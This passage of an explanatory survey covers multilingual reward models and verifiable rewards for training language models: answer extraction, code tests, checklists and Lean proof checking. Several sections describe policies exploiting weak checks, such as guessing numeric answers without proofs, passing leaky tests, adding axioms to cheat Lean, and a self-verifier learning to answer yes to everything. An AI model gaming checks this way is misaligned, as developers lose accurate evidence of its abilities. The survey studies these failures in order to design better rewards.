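Part of the contrast between the two studies is statistical and comes from their choice of examples. Burkert and colleagues picked 300 translations spread evenly over the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in normal use, where most scores are near the top. Fu and Liu's answers were all correct, which lowers their measure of agreement.

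Burkert and colleagues asked 53 models whether a sentence in its original language contained a grammar or spelling error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and most were close to 0. Linguists had written these sentences to fool language models, and scores on ordinary sentences were between 0.68 and 0.94. The models' mistakes were mostly in accepting incorrect sentences, so an LLM judge may well overlook a grammatical slip in an untranslated answer. Translation would probably hide the slip too.

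### Correcting the scores

The easiest change to an evaluator is to adjust its scores for each language. Zhou and colleagues estimated how generously each evaluator scored in each language and subtracted the difference from its scores. This reduced the gap in acceptance rates between languages by 61% on average.

This helps only a developer who uses one cut-off for several languages, because it doesn't change rankings within a language. The estimate also has to come from the same content in every language. If it came from the chatbot's everyday answers, and the Telugu ones really were worse, the correction would hide the difference in quality.

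The system also has to correctly identify the language it is scoring. Zhou and colleagues put English text around Hindi prompts, and an automatic language identifier labelled 44% of them as English. Applying the wrong cut-off to those raised the share accepted from 50% to 75%.

### Training on unlabelled text in the new language

If the evaluator ranks answers badly, a developer has to retrain or replace it. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, present a method called DIAL that needs labelled preferences only in English, plus unlabelled text in the target language. It adds two small output layers to a language model:

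- The reward layer learns from the English preferences in the usual way.
- The critic layer learns to give English and Korean text different scores, which measures how far apart the model's internal representations of the two are.

The language model then adjusts its representations to shrink the difference the critic found, while the reward layer continues to learn which English answers are better. If the model represents good English and good Korean answers similarly, the reward layer can score both.

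Wu and Choudhury justify this with a bound on the error in the target language:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{English}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of representations into the other. K limits how quickly the reward can change as a representation moves. The two terms correspond to the two things DIAL trains. But the critic gets no information about which Korean answers are good, so training could in principle match good Korean answers with bad English ones. The sets would then look alike, but the rewards would be wrong.

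In practice that doesn't seem to have happened. Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on Reddit answers translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Average accuracy was 62% with ordinary English training and 66% with DIAL. Training on labelled preferences in the target language also gave 66%, but DIAL didn't need those labels. The base model had only 2 billion parameters, and the Korean answers were machine translations, which may be easier to match with English than answers written by Koreans.

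DIAL fits poorly with Hong and colleagues' explanation. They credit English training with keeping the languages distinct inside the model, but DIAL improves accuracy by making the languages harder to tell apart. Perhaps careless training causes the rise in f, and the rise itself does no harm.

DIAL helped much less when the new domain was harder and not just worded differently. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model on short fragments of argument and had it grade long student essays. DIAL raised its rank correlation with the true grades from 0.51 to 0.56, but training on graded essays gave 0.86. Apparently, a model can't learn a skill by matching representations if the skill is missing from its labelled examples.

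### Training a multilingual judge

*M-Prometheus* instead trains judges on graded examples in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote questions in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, then wrote five answers to each, aiming for grades from 1 to 5. It also wrote an English explanation of each grade. The researchers added English examples and graded translations, and trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the mixture.

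The gains depend on the test. On MM-Eval, mostly written by native speakers, the largest judge rose from 68% to 77%, ahead of GPT-4o's 72%. On M-RewardBench, it fell from 81% to 80%. The training helped with safety, questions about language itself and spotting answers that mix languages, but the original Qwen models were better at judging ordinary chat.

The judges were also useful for picking answers. A small chatbot wrote 30 answers to each question in French, Chinese and Hindi, and the 7B judge chose one. Its choices beat the chatbot's default answers 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the same Qwen model before training. Training the model as a judge on English examples alone gave 61%, so about half the gain was possible without examples in other languages.

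The researchers also compared translated examples with ones written directly in each language, which bears on the confound in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on MM-Eval was 64.6% with English examples only, 62.8% after adding translated ones and 64.8% after adding original ones in the same three languages. The drop therefore seems to come from the translation rather than from the added languages.

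Changing the starting model mattered more than any of this. With the same English training, a judge built on Qwen2.5 scored 10 points higher on MM-Eval than one built on an older Mistral model, and 14 points higher on M-RewardBench. Models trained on a larger share of non-English text did not make better judges than Qwen.

### Training the chatbot with the evaluator unchanged

*CroCo* uses an unmodified reward model, whose preference training was only in English, to improve a chatbot in other languages. For each question, the chatbot writes 64 answers in the target language, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average, which earlier work in English had found to be a good contrast. The chatbot then trains on these pairs with DPO.

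In open-ended conversation, EuroLLM-9B's answers after training beat its earlier ones in all seven main languages, with length-controlled win rates of 54% to 58%. Under a second LLM judge, the win rates were 51% to 57%. The model also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. Its scores on tests of knowledge and comprehension changed little, by −1.3 to +1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues used no human graders, and all the languages use the Latin alphabet.

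They also tried training only on English questions and answers, which is task rewriting. Test scores rose by an average of 0.4 points across six other languages, compared with 0.9 for training in the target language. Italian accounts for that difference, and without it English-only training did slightly better (0.6 against 0.3). Training that improves answers in English can therefore also improve them in related languages, at least on tests like these, which measure little of how well the chatbot writes.

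The experiment did not test translated answers, or English questions paired with untranslated answers, so it is unknown how much Yang and colleagues' English question would help a reward model as good as this one.

### Choosing by cost

The options differ mainly in what a developer has to supply:

| Option | Labelled preferences | Translation | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the text alone | English | None | None |
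| Correct scores by language | English | A sample of matching texts | A language identifier |
| Query rewriting | English | Every question, once | Very little |
| Output transformation | English | Every answer | One translation per answer |
| Train on translated preferences | English | The whole training set | One training run per language |
| DIAL | English | None, but needs unlabelled text | One training run |
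| Multilingual judge | Graded examples from a strong model | None | Writing the examples, one training run and slower verdicts |

Output transformation requires a lot of translation when each question has many answers. *CroCo* used 20,000 questions with 64 answers each, so translating the answers would have meant 1.28 million translations per language. Query rewriting would have required no translation, because the questions were originally in English.

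Every option also needs trusted labels in the target language, because a developer can't otherwise tell whether it worked. About 250 labelled pairs are enough to measure 80% accuracy to within 5 percentage points. With that many Spanish pairs, a developer can compare several existing reward models in an afternoon, and should do so before paying for translation or training. Training on translated preferences costs more than reusing an English reward model and usually works worse, so it is hard to justify, although the results for Chinese chat show that it is worth testing.

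In some languages even 250 qualified judgements are hard to get. *SAGA* (2026) avoids preference labels for Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian by computing a reward with a parser, a program that analyses the grammatical structure of a sentence. Training on that reward improved the grammar of chatbots from four model families. A parser can detect the grammatical mistakes that LLM judges tend to accept and translators tend to correct, but it can't check whether the advice about mayonnaise is right.

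## Changing the task so that a program can check the answer

A parser can check the grammar of a Danish sentence. Most other checking programs accept only narrower answers, such as a number that matches an answer key, a letter from a list of options, or code that passes a set of tests. These programs are inexpensive to run, and a confident tone doesn't affect their results. But people rarely want just a number or a letter from a chatbot. Developers can rewrite the task to ask for an answer the program can check (task rewriting), or let the policy answer the original question freely and then convert its answer into a form the program accepts (output transformation).

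### From a proof to a number

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, rewrote proof problems about inequalities so that a program could check the answers. One of their examples starts as an exercise to prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b. An ordinary program can't tell whether a proof written in prose is sound, so they asked instead for the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. The answer is 2, which a program can compare with an answer key. (The next section covers translating proofs for a proof checker.)

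A complete solution to the new question has two parts:

- No constant above 2 works, because a = b = 1 gives a + b = 2 and √(ab) = 1.
- The constant 2 always works, because (√a − √b)² is never negative, and it expands to a + b − 2√(ab).

The original exercise required only a proof that 2 always works, but a policy can get the right number without one. It can divide a + b by √(ab) for a few pairs, get 2 for (1, 1), 2.5 for (1, 4) and 3.33 for (1, 9), and guess that the minimum is 2. The verifier accepts this answer, so a correct number doesn't show that the policy can prove the inequality.

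The new question can also be harder than the old one. If the exercise had been to prove the weaker statement a + b ≥ √(ab), the largest constant would still be 2, so the policy would have to find a stronger result than the exercise required.

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models on 200 new problems written by olympiad medallists. Half the problems asked for a constant, and half asked which of several relations, such as ≥ or <, holds between two expressions. One LLM judge checked the final answer, and four others each looked for one kind of faulty step. On average, the models gave the right answer 43.0% of the time, but only 5.0% of solutions had both the right answer and no faulty steps. Grok 3 mini's score fell from 71.5% to 6.0% when the steps were checked too. About 60% of all solutions drew a general conclusion from a few examples, as in the shortcut above, and 85% had a gap in the logic.

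The judge that looked for logical gaps agreed with human labels 96% of the time, so overly strict judging probably explains little of the drop. The limit of 10,000 tokens per solution was a bigger problem for some models. OpenAI's o3 produced fully sound solutions 21% of the time under that limit and about 31% with a higher one.

Human graders have found smaller gaps. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs that language models wrote and people marked right or wrong. When a correct proof was required as well as a correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%.

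*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) pairs research-level proof problems with follow-up questions that have numerical answers. In results updated in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions and gave complete proofs for an estimated 49% of the main problems. That estimate is based on only 39 graded proofs, and two mathematicians grading the same proof gave exactly the same mark 56% of the time.

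One of these problems is to find a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain type, and its follow-up questions are about the values in three particular cases. One model found a formula that contained a long sum. Such a formula isn't closed, but it can produce all three values.

The gap between a model's score on final answers and its score on proofs varies so much between models that a developer can't estimate the proof score by applying a fixed correction to the answer score. Ranking two models by their final answers might even put them in the wrong order, if one guesses well and the other reasons well.

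### Rewriting questions in bulk

Making an answer easy to check can also make it easy to guess. Suppose a policy can work out 20% of a set of problems and guesses the rest. If each question has four options, the policy gets 40% right, and half of the rewarded answers are guesses. With two options, it gets 60% right, and two thirds of the rewarded answers are guesses. If it has to produce a number instead of choosing an option, it worked out nearly all the rewarded answers.

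Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, therefore removed the options from multiple-choice maths questions. Their sources contained 117,018 such questions. Llama-3.1-405B processed each one in four steps:

1. It listed the important details and planned how to rewrite the question.
2. It rewrote the question without options.
3. It checked whether the rewrite had changed, lost or added any information, and whether the question made sense alone.
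4. It checked that the output of the earlier steps was complete.

The third step matters because some questions depend on their answer options. For example, "Which of these numbers is prime?" has infinitely many correct answers if the list is removed.

After these steps, 88,983 questions remained. Albalak and colleagues then had two Llama models try to solve them, and kept a question only if at least one attempt matched the recorded answer and the smaller model did not always solve it. Further filtering left 47,010 questions, or 40% of the original number. More than half of these were still difficult for the smaller model, which solved them less than 40% of the time.

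The published accuracy figures measure how well the filters detect unsuitable questions, not how often a rewritten question still has the recorded answer. The filter for multiple-choice questions, for example, found over 98% of them. The solving test provides some evidence about the rewritten questions, but Albalak and colleagues point out that the recorded answer could be a common mistake that the models also make. The test also removes good questions that were too hard for both models.

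Albalak and colleagues left out proof problems, but *DeepTheorem* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned 121,000 theorems into statements to prove or disprove. A language model wrote variants of each theorem that either follow from it or contradict it. If the theorem concludes that x > 1, one variant might conclude that x > 0, which must also be true, and another that x < 1, which must be false. The model being trained writes an argument ending in "proved" or "disproved". A program rewards the correct verdict and ignores the argument, apart from a few checks for degenerate text.

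The logic works only when the original theorem is true. If x is 0.5, the statement x > 1 is false, but both variants are true.

The original labels came from o3-mini, which wrote a proof or disproof of every theorem, and another model checked that each one matched its theorem. o3-mini's results on the paper's test problems give a rough idea of how reliable such labels are. It gave the right verdict on every version of a theorem 68% of the time. With about three versions per theorem, that works out to about 88% for a single verdict if its errors are independent. The training labels may be more or less accurate than this, because the training theorems differ in difficulty from the test problems and the extra check removed some errors.

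Even so, rewarding only the verdict improved the proofs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of competition problems:

| Training | Theorems with every verdict right | Proof quality, scored by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating o3-mini's proofs | 32.9% | 25.2 |
| Reward for the right verdict | 47.2% | 34.0 |

Part of the improvement in proof quality is automatic, because GPT-4o's score includes whether the conclusion is correct.

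In *DeepTheorem*, Zhang and colleagues print one of the trained model's proofs, which they say was not specially chosen. The problem is to decide whether more than n integers can return to their starting values when a polynomial P of degree n with integer coefficients is applied k times in a row. The model answers "disproved", which is right and would earn the full reward. But its argument relies on the claim that P has at most n integer "preperiodic points", meaning integers that eventually enter a repeating cycle when P is applied repeatedly. The model gives no reason for this claim, which is false because x² − 2 has degree 2 but five such integers, from −2 to 2. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the proof as clear and correct.

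### Extracting the answer from free text

Without changing the question, a developer can extract the final answer from the policy's output and convert it to a standard form. This is a small-scale output transformation, and even a full stop can make it fail.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) reports the audit of four maths verifiers that Gupta and Joshi describe. Xin took 4,990 correct answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction in another notation. Rejecting a rewritten answer is therefore always an error, so nobody has to judge the rejections by hand.

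With the default settings of math-verify, a widely used library, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, although such errors are usually blamed on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. The library could accept an expression and then reject the same expression with a full stop added. Another configuration of the library gave a different verdict on half of the variants.

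Verifiers with similar error rates can also fail for different reasons. One of the four crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the variants and accepted all the others. A developer who counts a crash as a wrong answer penalizes the policy for a software bug.

The same verifier also accepted some wrong numbers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. When Xin added 1 to the correct answer, the verifier accepted none of the results below 10,000 and all of those at or above 10,000, so the overall acceptance rate of 16% describes neither group well. Training a policy with this verifier would not penalize small errors in calculations with large numbers.

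These percentages don't measure how often a verifier wrongly rejects answers in practice, because policies don't write all the variants equally often. Xin cites a false-rejection rate of about 38% on real model outputs, which also included answers such as unreduced fractions. A developer can easily avoid many of these errors by removing stray spaces and final punctuation before the comparison.

Other cases need an understanding of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle, but a rule that compares numbers would compare 1.57 with 90. A language model can use the context to recognize that they match, but the more freedom it has, the more it can improve the answer. If a question asks for x + y and the policy stops after finding x = 3 and y = 4, an extractor might report 7. The policy then gets credit for a step it never took,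 just as it did when a translator corrected "gema" to "yolk".

*RePro* (2026) splits the work into two steps to prevent this. The first copies a value exactly as it appears in the solution, without calculating anything. The second checks that the value is what the question asked for. If the solution contains 3, 4 and 7, and the question asked for the value that equals 7, the second step should reject 3 and 4 and accept 7. If 7 never appears in the solution, the first step has no correct value to copy.

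A model can also rewrite a whole solution into a form that is easier to check. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a second rewrites the solution so that a verifier can follow it. The second model must keep the first one's final answer, even if that answer is wrong. Otherwise it could solve the problem again, and the verdict would not show whether the original answer was right.

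The requirement covers only the final answer. If the original solution reached 2 by trying a few pairs, the second model can supply the missing proof and still meet the requirement. This is harmless if the developer only wants to know whether 2 is correct, but it's a problem if the developer uses the verdict to reward the first model's reasoning.

### Choosing between two answers

Open-ended requests have no answer key. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, create one by adding multiple-choice options, the opposite of what *Big-Math* does. They call their method VMR-RLVR. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on a verifier's verdicts.

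The method starts with about 20,000 questions from existing preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The policy receives the question and both answers, labelled A and B in random order. It reasons about them and ends its output with one of the two letters. A simple rule gives a reward of 1 if the letter belongs to the preferred answer and 0 otherwise.

With the mayonnaise question, the policy would say which of two explanations is better instead of explaining how to rescue the sauce. This trains it to judge answers, and the developer has to hope that it also gets better at writing them. Random guessing would earn a reward half the time. The rule always identifies the chosen letter correctly, but it rewards the wrong choice when the preference label is wrong. If people tended to prefer the longer answer, the policy could also beat guessing simply by choosing the longer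 one.

In early experiments with only these choices, the policy's answers became very short, which is unsurprising when the required answer is one letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore added some ordinary training, in which the policy wrote full answers to a 5% sample of another set of prompts and a conventional reward model scored them. This part had a weight of 0.1 in the training objective.

They compared the method with ordinary reward-model training on the same number of examples. Each figure is an average over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following:

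| Starting model | Before training | Reward model only | VMR-RLVR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | +3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | +2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | +0.50 |

Unlike the two DeepSeek models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, and it gained little from the method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that can already reason well.

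The gains were uneven across tests. For the 14B DeepSeek model, nearly three quarters of the average gain of 3.29 points came from AlpacaEval, which rose by 10.6 points, and one creative-writing test, which rose by 6.1. The average also combines tests scored on different scales, so a test scored out of 10 hardly affects it. For the 8B model, four fifths of the gain came from two tests of instruction following. On one of them, ordinary training lowered the score by 7 points, but VMR-RLVR did not.

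The small portion of ordinary training matters more than its size suggests. Zhang and colleagues also trained the 14B model on the same multiple-choice questions but drew the 5% sample from those questions' prompts instead of a broader collection. The average score fell from 40.76 to 35.60. This 5.16-point drop, caused by changing about 1,000 prompts with a low weight, is larger than the 3.29-point gain credited to VMR-RLVR. When both methods used prompts from the multiple-choice set, VMR-RLVR's advantage was 1.75 points.

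Preference pairs contain information that ordinary reward training doesn't use, so Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on the same pairs with DPO, but it scored only 33.77. This suggests that making the policy reason about the pairs is more useful than just raising the probability of the preferred answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the DPO run included no ordinary reward training. A run with only the 5% sample would have shown how much the choices themselves added.

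### Running code or reading it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that removes the duplicates from a list of recipes. A developer can make the result testable by rewriting the task to specify an interface, such as a Python function called `dedupe` that takes a list of recipe names and returns it without repeats, in the original order. A test can then call the function with the list "aioli", "mayo", "aioli" and check that it returns "aioli", "mayo".

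Passing that test shows that the function works on one input. Several unsatisfactory programs could also pass:

- A function that returns "aioli", "mayo" whatever the input.
- The line `return list(set(recipes))`, which removes repeats but doesn't preserve the order. With only two names left, the order may be right by luck.
- A function that treats "Aioli" and "aioli" as different recipes, although the user would call them duplicates.

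More tests would expose the fixed output and the lost order. But if the developer derived them from the rewritten task, they would still miss the problem with "Aioli", because that task doesn't require the program to ignore capital letters. A correct function can also fail because of its interface, for example if it is named `remove_duplicates` and the tests call `dedupe`.

Weak tests are common even in well-known benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software projects, and each project's tests are run on the result. Xin cites a 2026 measurement by Rajan, who found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks accept a patch known to be incorrect. The share of accepted patches that are wrong could be much lower or higher than 28.5%, depending on how often models write incorrect patches that the tests accept.

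Training rewards a policy for finding such loopholes, but the damage isn't always large. Xin also cites an experiment in which Zhang compared training on leaky tests with training on stricter ones and found limited effects. The faults that Egashira and colleagues planted did far more harm when the policy could easily learn to trigger them, and a policy can learn little from a loophole that works for only one task.

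The people who maintain a software project may reject a working patch because it is hard to read, repeats a function the project already has, or changes unrelated files. Tests rarely detect these problems, so a developer who wants patches that maintainers would accept has to check for them separately.

An LLM judge can read the original request and the program, notice that the user probably wanted "Aioli" and "aioli" merged, and comment on the style. If the judge is weak in the programming language, another model can translate the program into Python or explain it in English. Both are output transformations, and they can hide bugs just as translating a Spanish text can hide its mistakes. For example, "This function removes duplicate recipes from a list" is a true description of the version that loses the order. A model that translates the program into Python may also correct the bug without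 mentioning it.

The judge can also react to text that doesn't affect what the program does. Comments such as "# good" and "# bad" misled the reward models in *reWordBench*, but they don't change test results. It therefore makes sense to run the tests first and have a judge or a person read the programs that pass. Comments then can't get a failing program accepted, and the judge may catch problems the tests don't cover.

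### Splitting one judgement into yes-or-no checks

If no program can check the whole answer, the developer can replace "Is this good?" with several narrower questions. The policy still receives the original request, so this is a form of query rewriting.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested this on instructions such as "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'." A language model turns each instruction into a checklist before training begins. For this one, the questions might be whether there are exactly three bullet points, whether each is about Paris, and whether the answer avoids "travel". During training, an LLM verifier answers each question separately, and the reward is the share of yes answers:

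$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k$$

K is the number of questions, and J_k is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. An answer that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3.

Averaging the verdicts on a checklist of K items reduces random error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K), so longer checklists give steadier scores. The disadvantage is that an answer that breaks one rule still earns most of the reward.

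Dash and colleagues found that when their smaller verifier gave one verdict on a whole answer, it accepted 47.7% of the answers that met every requirement and rejected 66.2% of the others. When it judged one requirement at a time, these rates rose to 87.3% and 71.7%.

Suppose an instruction has five requirements, and one answer meets all five while another misses one. If errors are independent, the checklist scores the better answer higher 70% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 57% for single verdicts. But the checklist's average reward is 0.87 for the better answer and 0.76 for the other, so the incentive to meet the last requirement is small.

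Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small chatbot, and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose requirements a program can check. The chatbot started at 73.9%:

| Reward | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Checklist, 20B verifier | 84.2% |
| Single verdict, 20B verifier | 80.8% |
| Checklist, 120B verifier | 85.0% |
| Single verdict, 120B verifier | 85.6% |
| Rule-based program | 88.9% |

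The checklist helped the smaller verifier, but the larger one did about as well without it. Sheng and colleagues also got better results by splitting the work among specialized judges, which agreed well with human labels. A single judge that had to look for every kind of fault agreed poorly.

The quality of the questions mattered a great deal. In shorter training runs, Dash and colleagues varied who wrote the checklist:

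| Source of the checklist | 20B verifier | 120B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained chatbot | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

With the smaller verifier, replacing the chatbot's checklist questions with DeepSeek-R1's gained 7.3 points. Then switching to the larger verifier gained only another 1.6. A poor checklist might ask about something the user never requested, such as whether the answer is engaging, combine two requirements in one question, or omit a requirement.

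The verifier still has to be competent at the narrower questions. Training with DeepSeek-R1's checklists produced no improvement when the untrained chatbot was the verifier. When the policy was its own verifier and kept changing during training, its score fell to 55.1%, apparently because it learned to answer yes to nearly everything. Dash and colleagues prevented this by also training it on labelled verdicts and penalizing suspicious yes answers. The best result was then only 77.0%, after a shorter run.

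How the checks are combined into a reward also affects how much reward a policy can get by guessing. *StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance, rewrites some multiple-choice exam questions as separate true-or-false statements and rewards the policy for the share it gets right. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. Guessing on four true-or-false statements gets half of them right on average, but all four only one time in 16. Requiring every answer to be correct therefore discourages guessing, but it also gives the policy no reward for getting three right.

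IFEval suits checklists unusually well because its requirements are separate and easy to state. Even so, a response can meet them without doing the task. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for two science fiction books and their authors, with "Happy Reading!" at the end. The rule-based checks test for two list items and the closing phrase, so a list of two cookbooks with that ending would pass.

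## Formalizing the problem or the finished proof

If the requested answer is a number instead of a proof, a program can check the result but not the argument. A proof checker is a program that can check the argument too. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from a few axioms or earlier theorems. Lean is the proof checker that AI developers use most, and its community library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems to build on.

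Lean can check only proofs written in its own formal language, so a developer can either translate the problem into Lean and have the policy write its proof in Lean (task rewriting), or let the policy write an ordinary proof and then translate it into Lean (output transformation). Autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean, can be used for either.

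### What Lean guarantees

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement is true, but it may not be the one the author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk".

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but a hasty translation into Lean might read "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. It still compiles, which shows only that it is grammatical Lean. No proof of it would compile, so somebody would eventually notice the mistake, but a wrong statement that is easy to prove is more dangerous because its proof would compile.

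A policy might also try to cheat, for example by adding an axiom that assumes the result. A Lean tool called Comparator, described on the package site Reservoir, guards against this by checking the submitted proof against a trusted copy of the statement and a list of permitted axioms. Lean has had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof, so developers sometimes also run a second, independent checker.

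### One theorem by both routes

Take the theorem that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 whenever n is odd. An ordinary proof has three steps:

1. Write n as 2k + 1.
2. Then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
3. Either k or k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is even and 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8.

In Lean, the statement could be:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : ∃ k : ℤ, n = 2 * k + 1) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1
```

For any integer n, if there is an integer k with n = 2k + 1, then 8 divides n² − 1.

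If the developer formalizes the problem, the policy receives this line and writes a Lean proof of it. Only the line itself can be mistranslated, for example in these ways:

- The translator writes "for every k" (∀) instead of "there is a k" (∃). No number equals 2k + 1 for every k, so the theorem covers no cases and is trivially true. The policy can prove it without mentioning squares.
- The translator writes 4 instead of 8. The theorem is true but weaker, and the policy can skip step 3.
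- The translator leaves out the condition that n is odd. The theorem is then false, since n = 2 gives 3, and a policy that could have solved the real problem earns nothing.

Someone who knows Lean can catch all three by reading one line, without looking at the proof. If the line used terms defined elsewhere, they would have to check those definitions too.

If the developer translates the finished proof instead, the same errors can occur in the statement and in every step. Suppose a step in the policy's proof claims that k is always even, which is false for k = 1. The translator may instead write that k(k + 1) is even, which is true. Lean then accepts a proof that the policy didn't write, which is a problem if the developer is rewarding the policy's reasoning.

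Lean can also reject a sound proof. Suppose the policy's proof is correct, but the translator can't find the Mathlib theorem about consecutive integers. Lean then rejects the result. A rejection can therefore mean that the proof is wrong, that the translation is wrong, or that a step obvious to any reader needs more detail. The risk of rejecting a correct proof grows with its length. If a translator gets each step of a correct proof through Lean 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, a 20-step proof passes only 36% of the time.

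### Provers that work in Lean

The best-known early success came from formalizing the problem. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved in Lean three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and the combined score was enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so autoformalization couldn't distort them.

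AlphaProof used autoformalization for its training problems, where mistakes do much less harm. Lean can check a proof or disproof of a mistranslated problem, so the problem still works as an exercise.

Provers have improved quickly since then. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of school and competition problems, and a system from Axiom Math solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

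With provers this good, checking that a statement was formalized correctly can be harder than proving it. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, whose statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Someone would have to read those lines to know whether a proof of the Lean statement proved the conjecture itself.

### How often a translated statement is faithful

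In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two LLM judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their own system was a GPT-5.2 agent that could search Mathlib and test its drafts in Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were accepted for only 57.7%.

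The judges were somewhat too strict. Three human reviewers looked at all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test, and a majority found 13 faithful. An expert confirmed that about 96% of a sample of accepted translations were faithful. These figures imply that about 70% of the agent's compiling translations were faithful.

One statement was that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's Lean translation looks almost word for word, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation is false. The problem is easy to miss, as shown by the three reviewers' scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

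Letting GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages helped it a lot but also produced many more plausible-looking mistakes:

| GPT-5.2, out of 227 statements | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Lean's error messages | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |

An agent that revises a statement until it compiles can succeed by changing what the statement means, so compiling is a poor reward for training a translator.

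Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% and 96% of the statements to compile in one attempt, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% for each. Two other AI reviewers examined the 54 rejected translations and attributed only 4 of the rejections to translator errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both translators may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, these models probably make few mistakes on textbook statements.

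A judge's rejections are also less likely to be correct when the translator is better. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if 1% are unfaithful, only 8% of its rejections are correct. A developer using a strong translator should have a person review the rejections before discarding the problems.

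### Translating a finished proof step by step

When a proof already exists, its steps must be translated faithfully as well as its statement. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates students' written proofs into Lean, checks each step, and translates the Lean version back into ordinary language so that the student can compare it with the original. In the user study, 23 people submitted 137 proofs.

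The tool changed the meaning of about 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones, often by silently fixing the mistake. At 2% per step, a correct 20-step proof has a 33% chance of at least one altered step, assuming the changes are independent.

Some steps passed for the wrong reason. In one case, an equation had reduced to 0 = 0. In another, the prover had used the proof's conclusion to justify a step leading to it. An incorrect step could also pass if the tool misclassified it as a known fact, because the tool doesn't verify known facts.

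The tool rejected some correct steps too, for instance when the theorem they relied on was missing from its libraries. Even when the tool was right to reject a step, its explanation often didn't help. Experts judged that 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps accurately described what was wrong.

Showing students the back-translation was a useful safeguard. They spotted 83% of the unfaithful steps, and several found their own mistakes by noticing that the verified version differed from what they had written. But they tended to look first at the steps marked as errors, and sometimes missed a changed step that the tool had marked as correct. Guo and colleagues built the tool to be cheap and fast enough for a class. They expect stronger models to reject fewer correct steps and perhaps alter slightly fewer steps.

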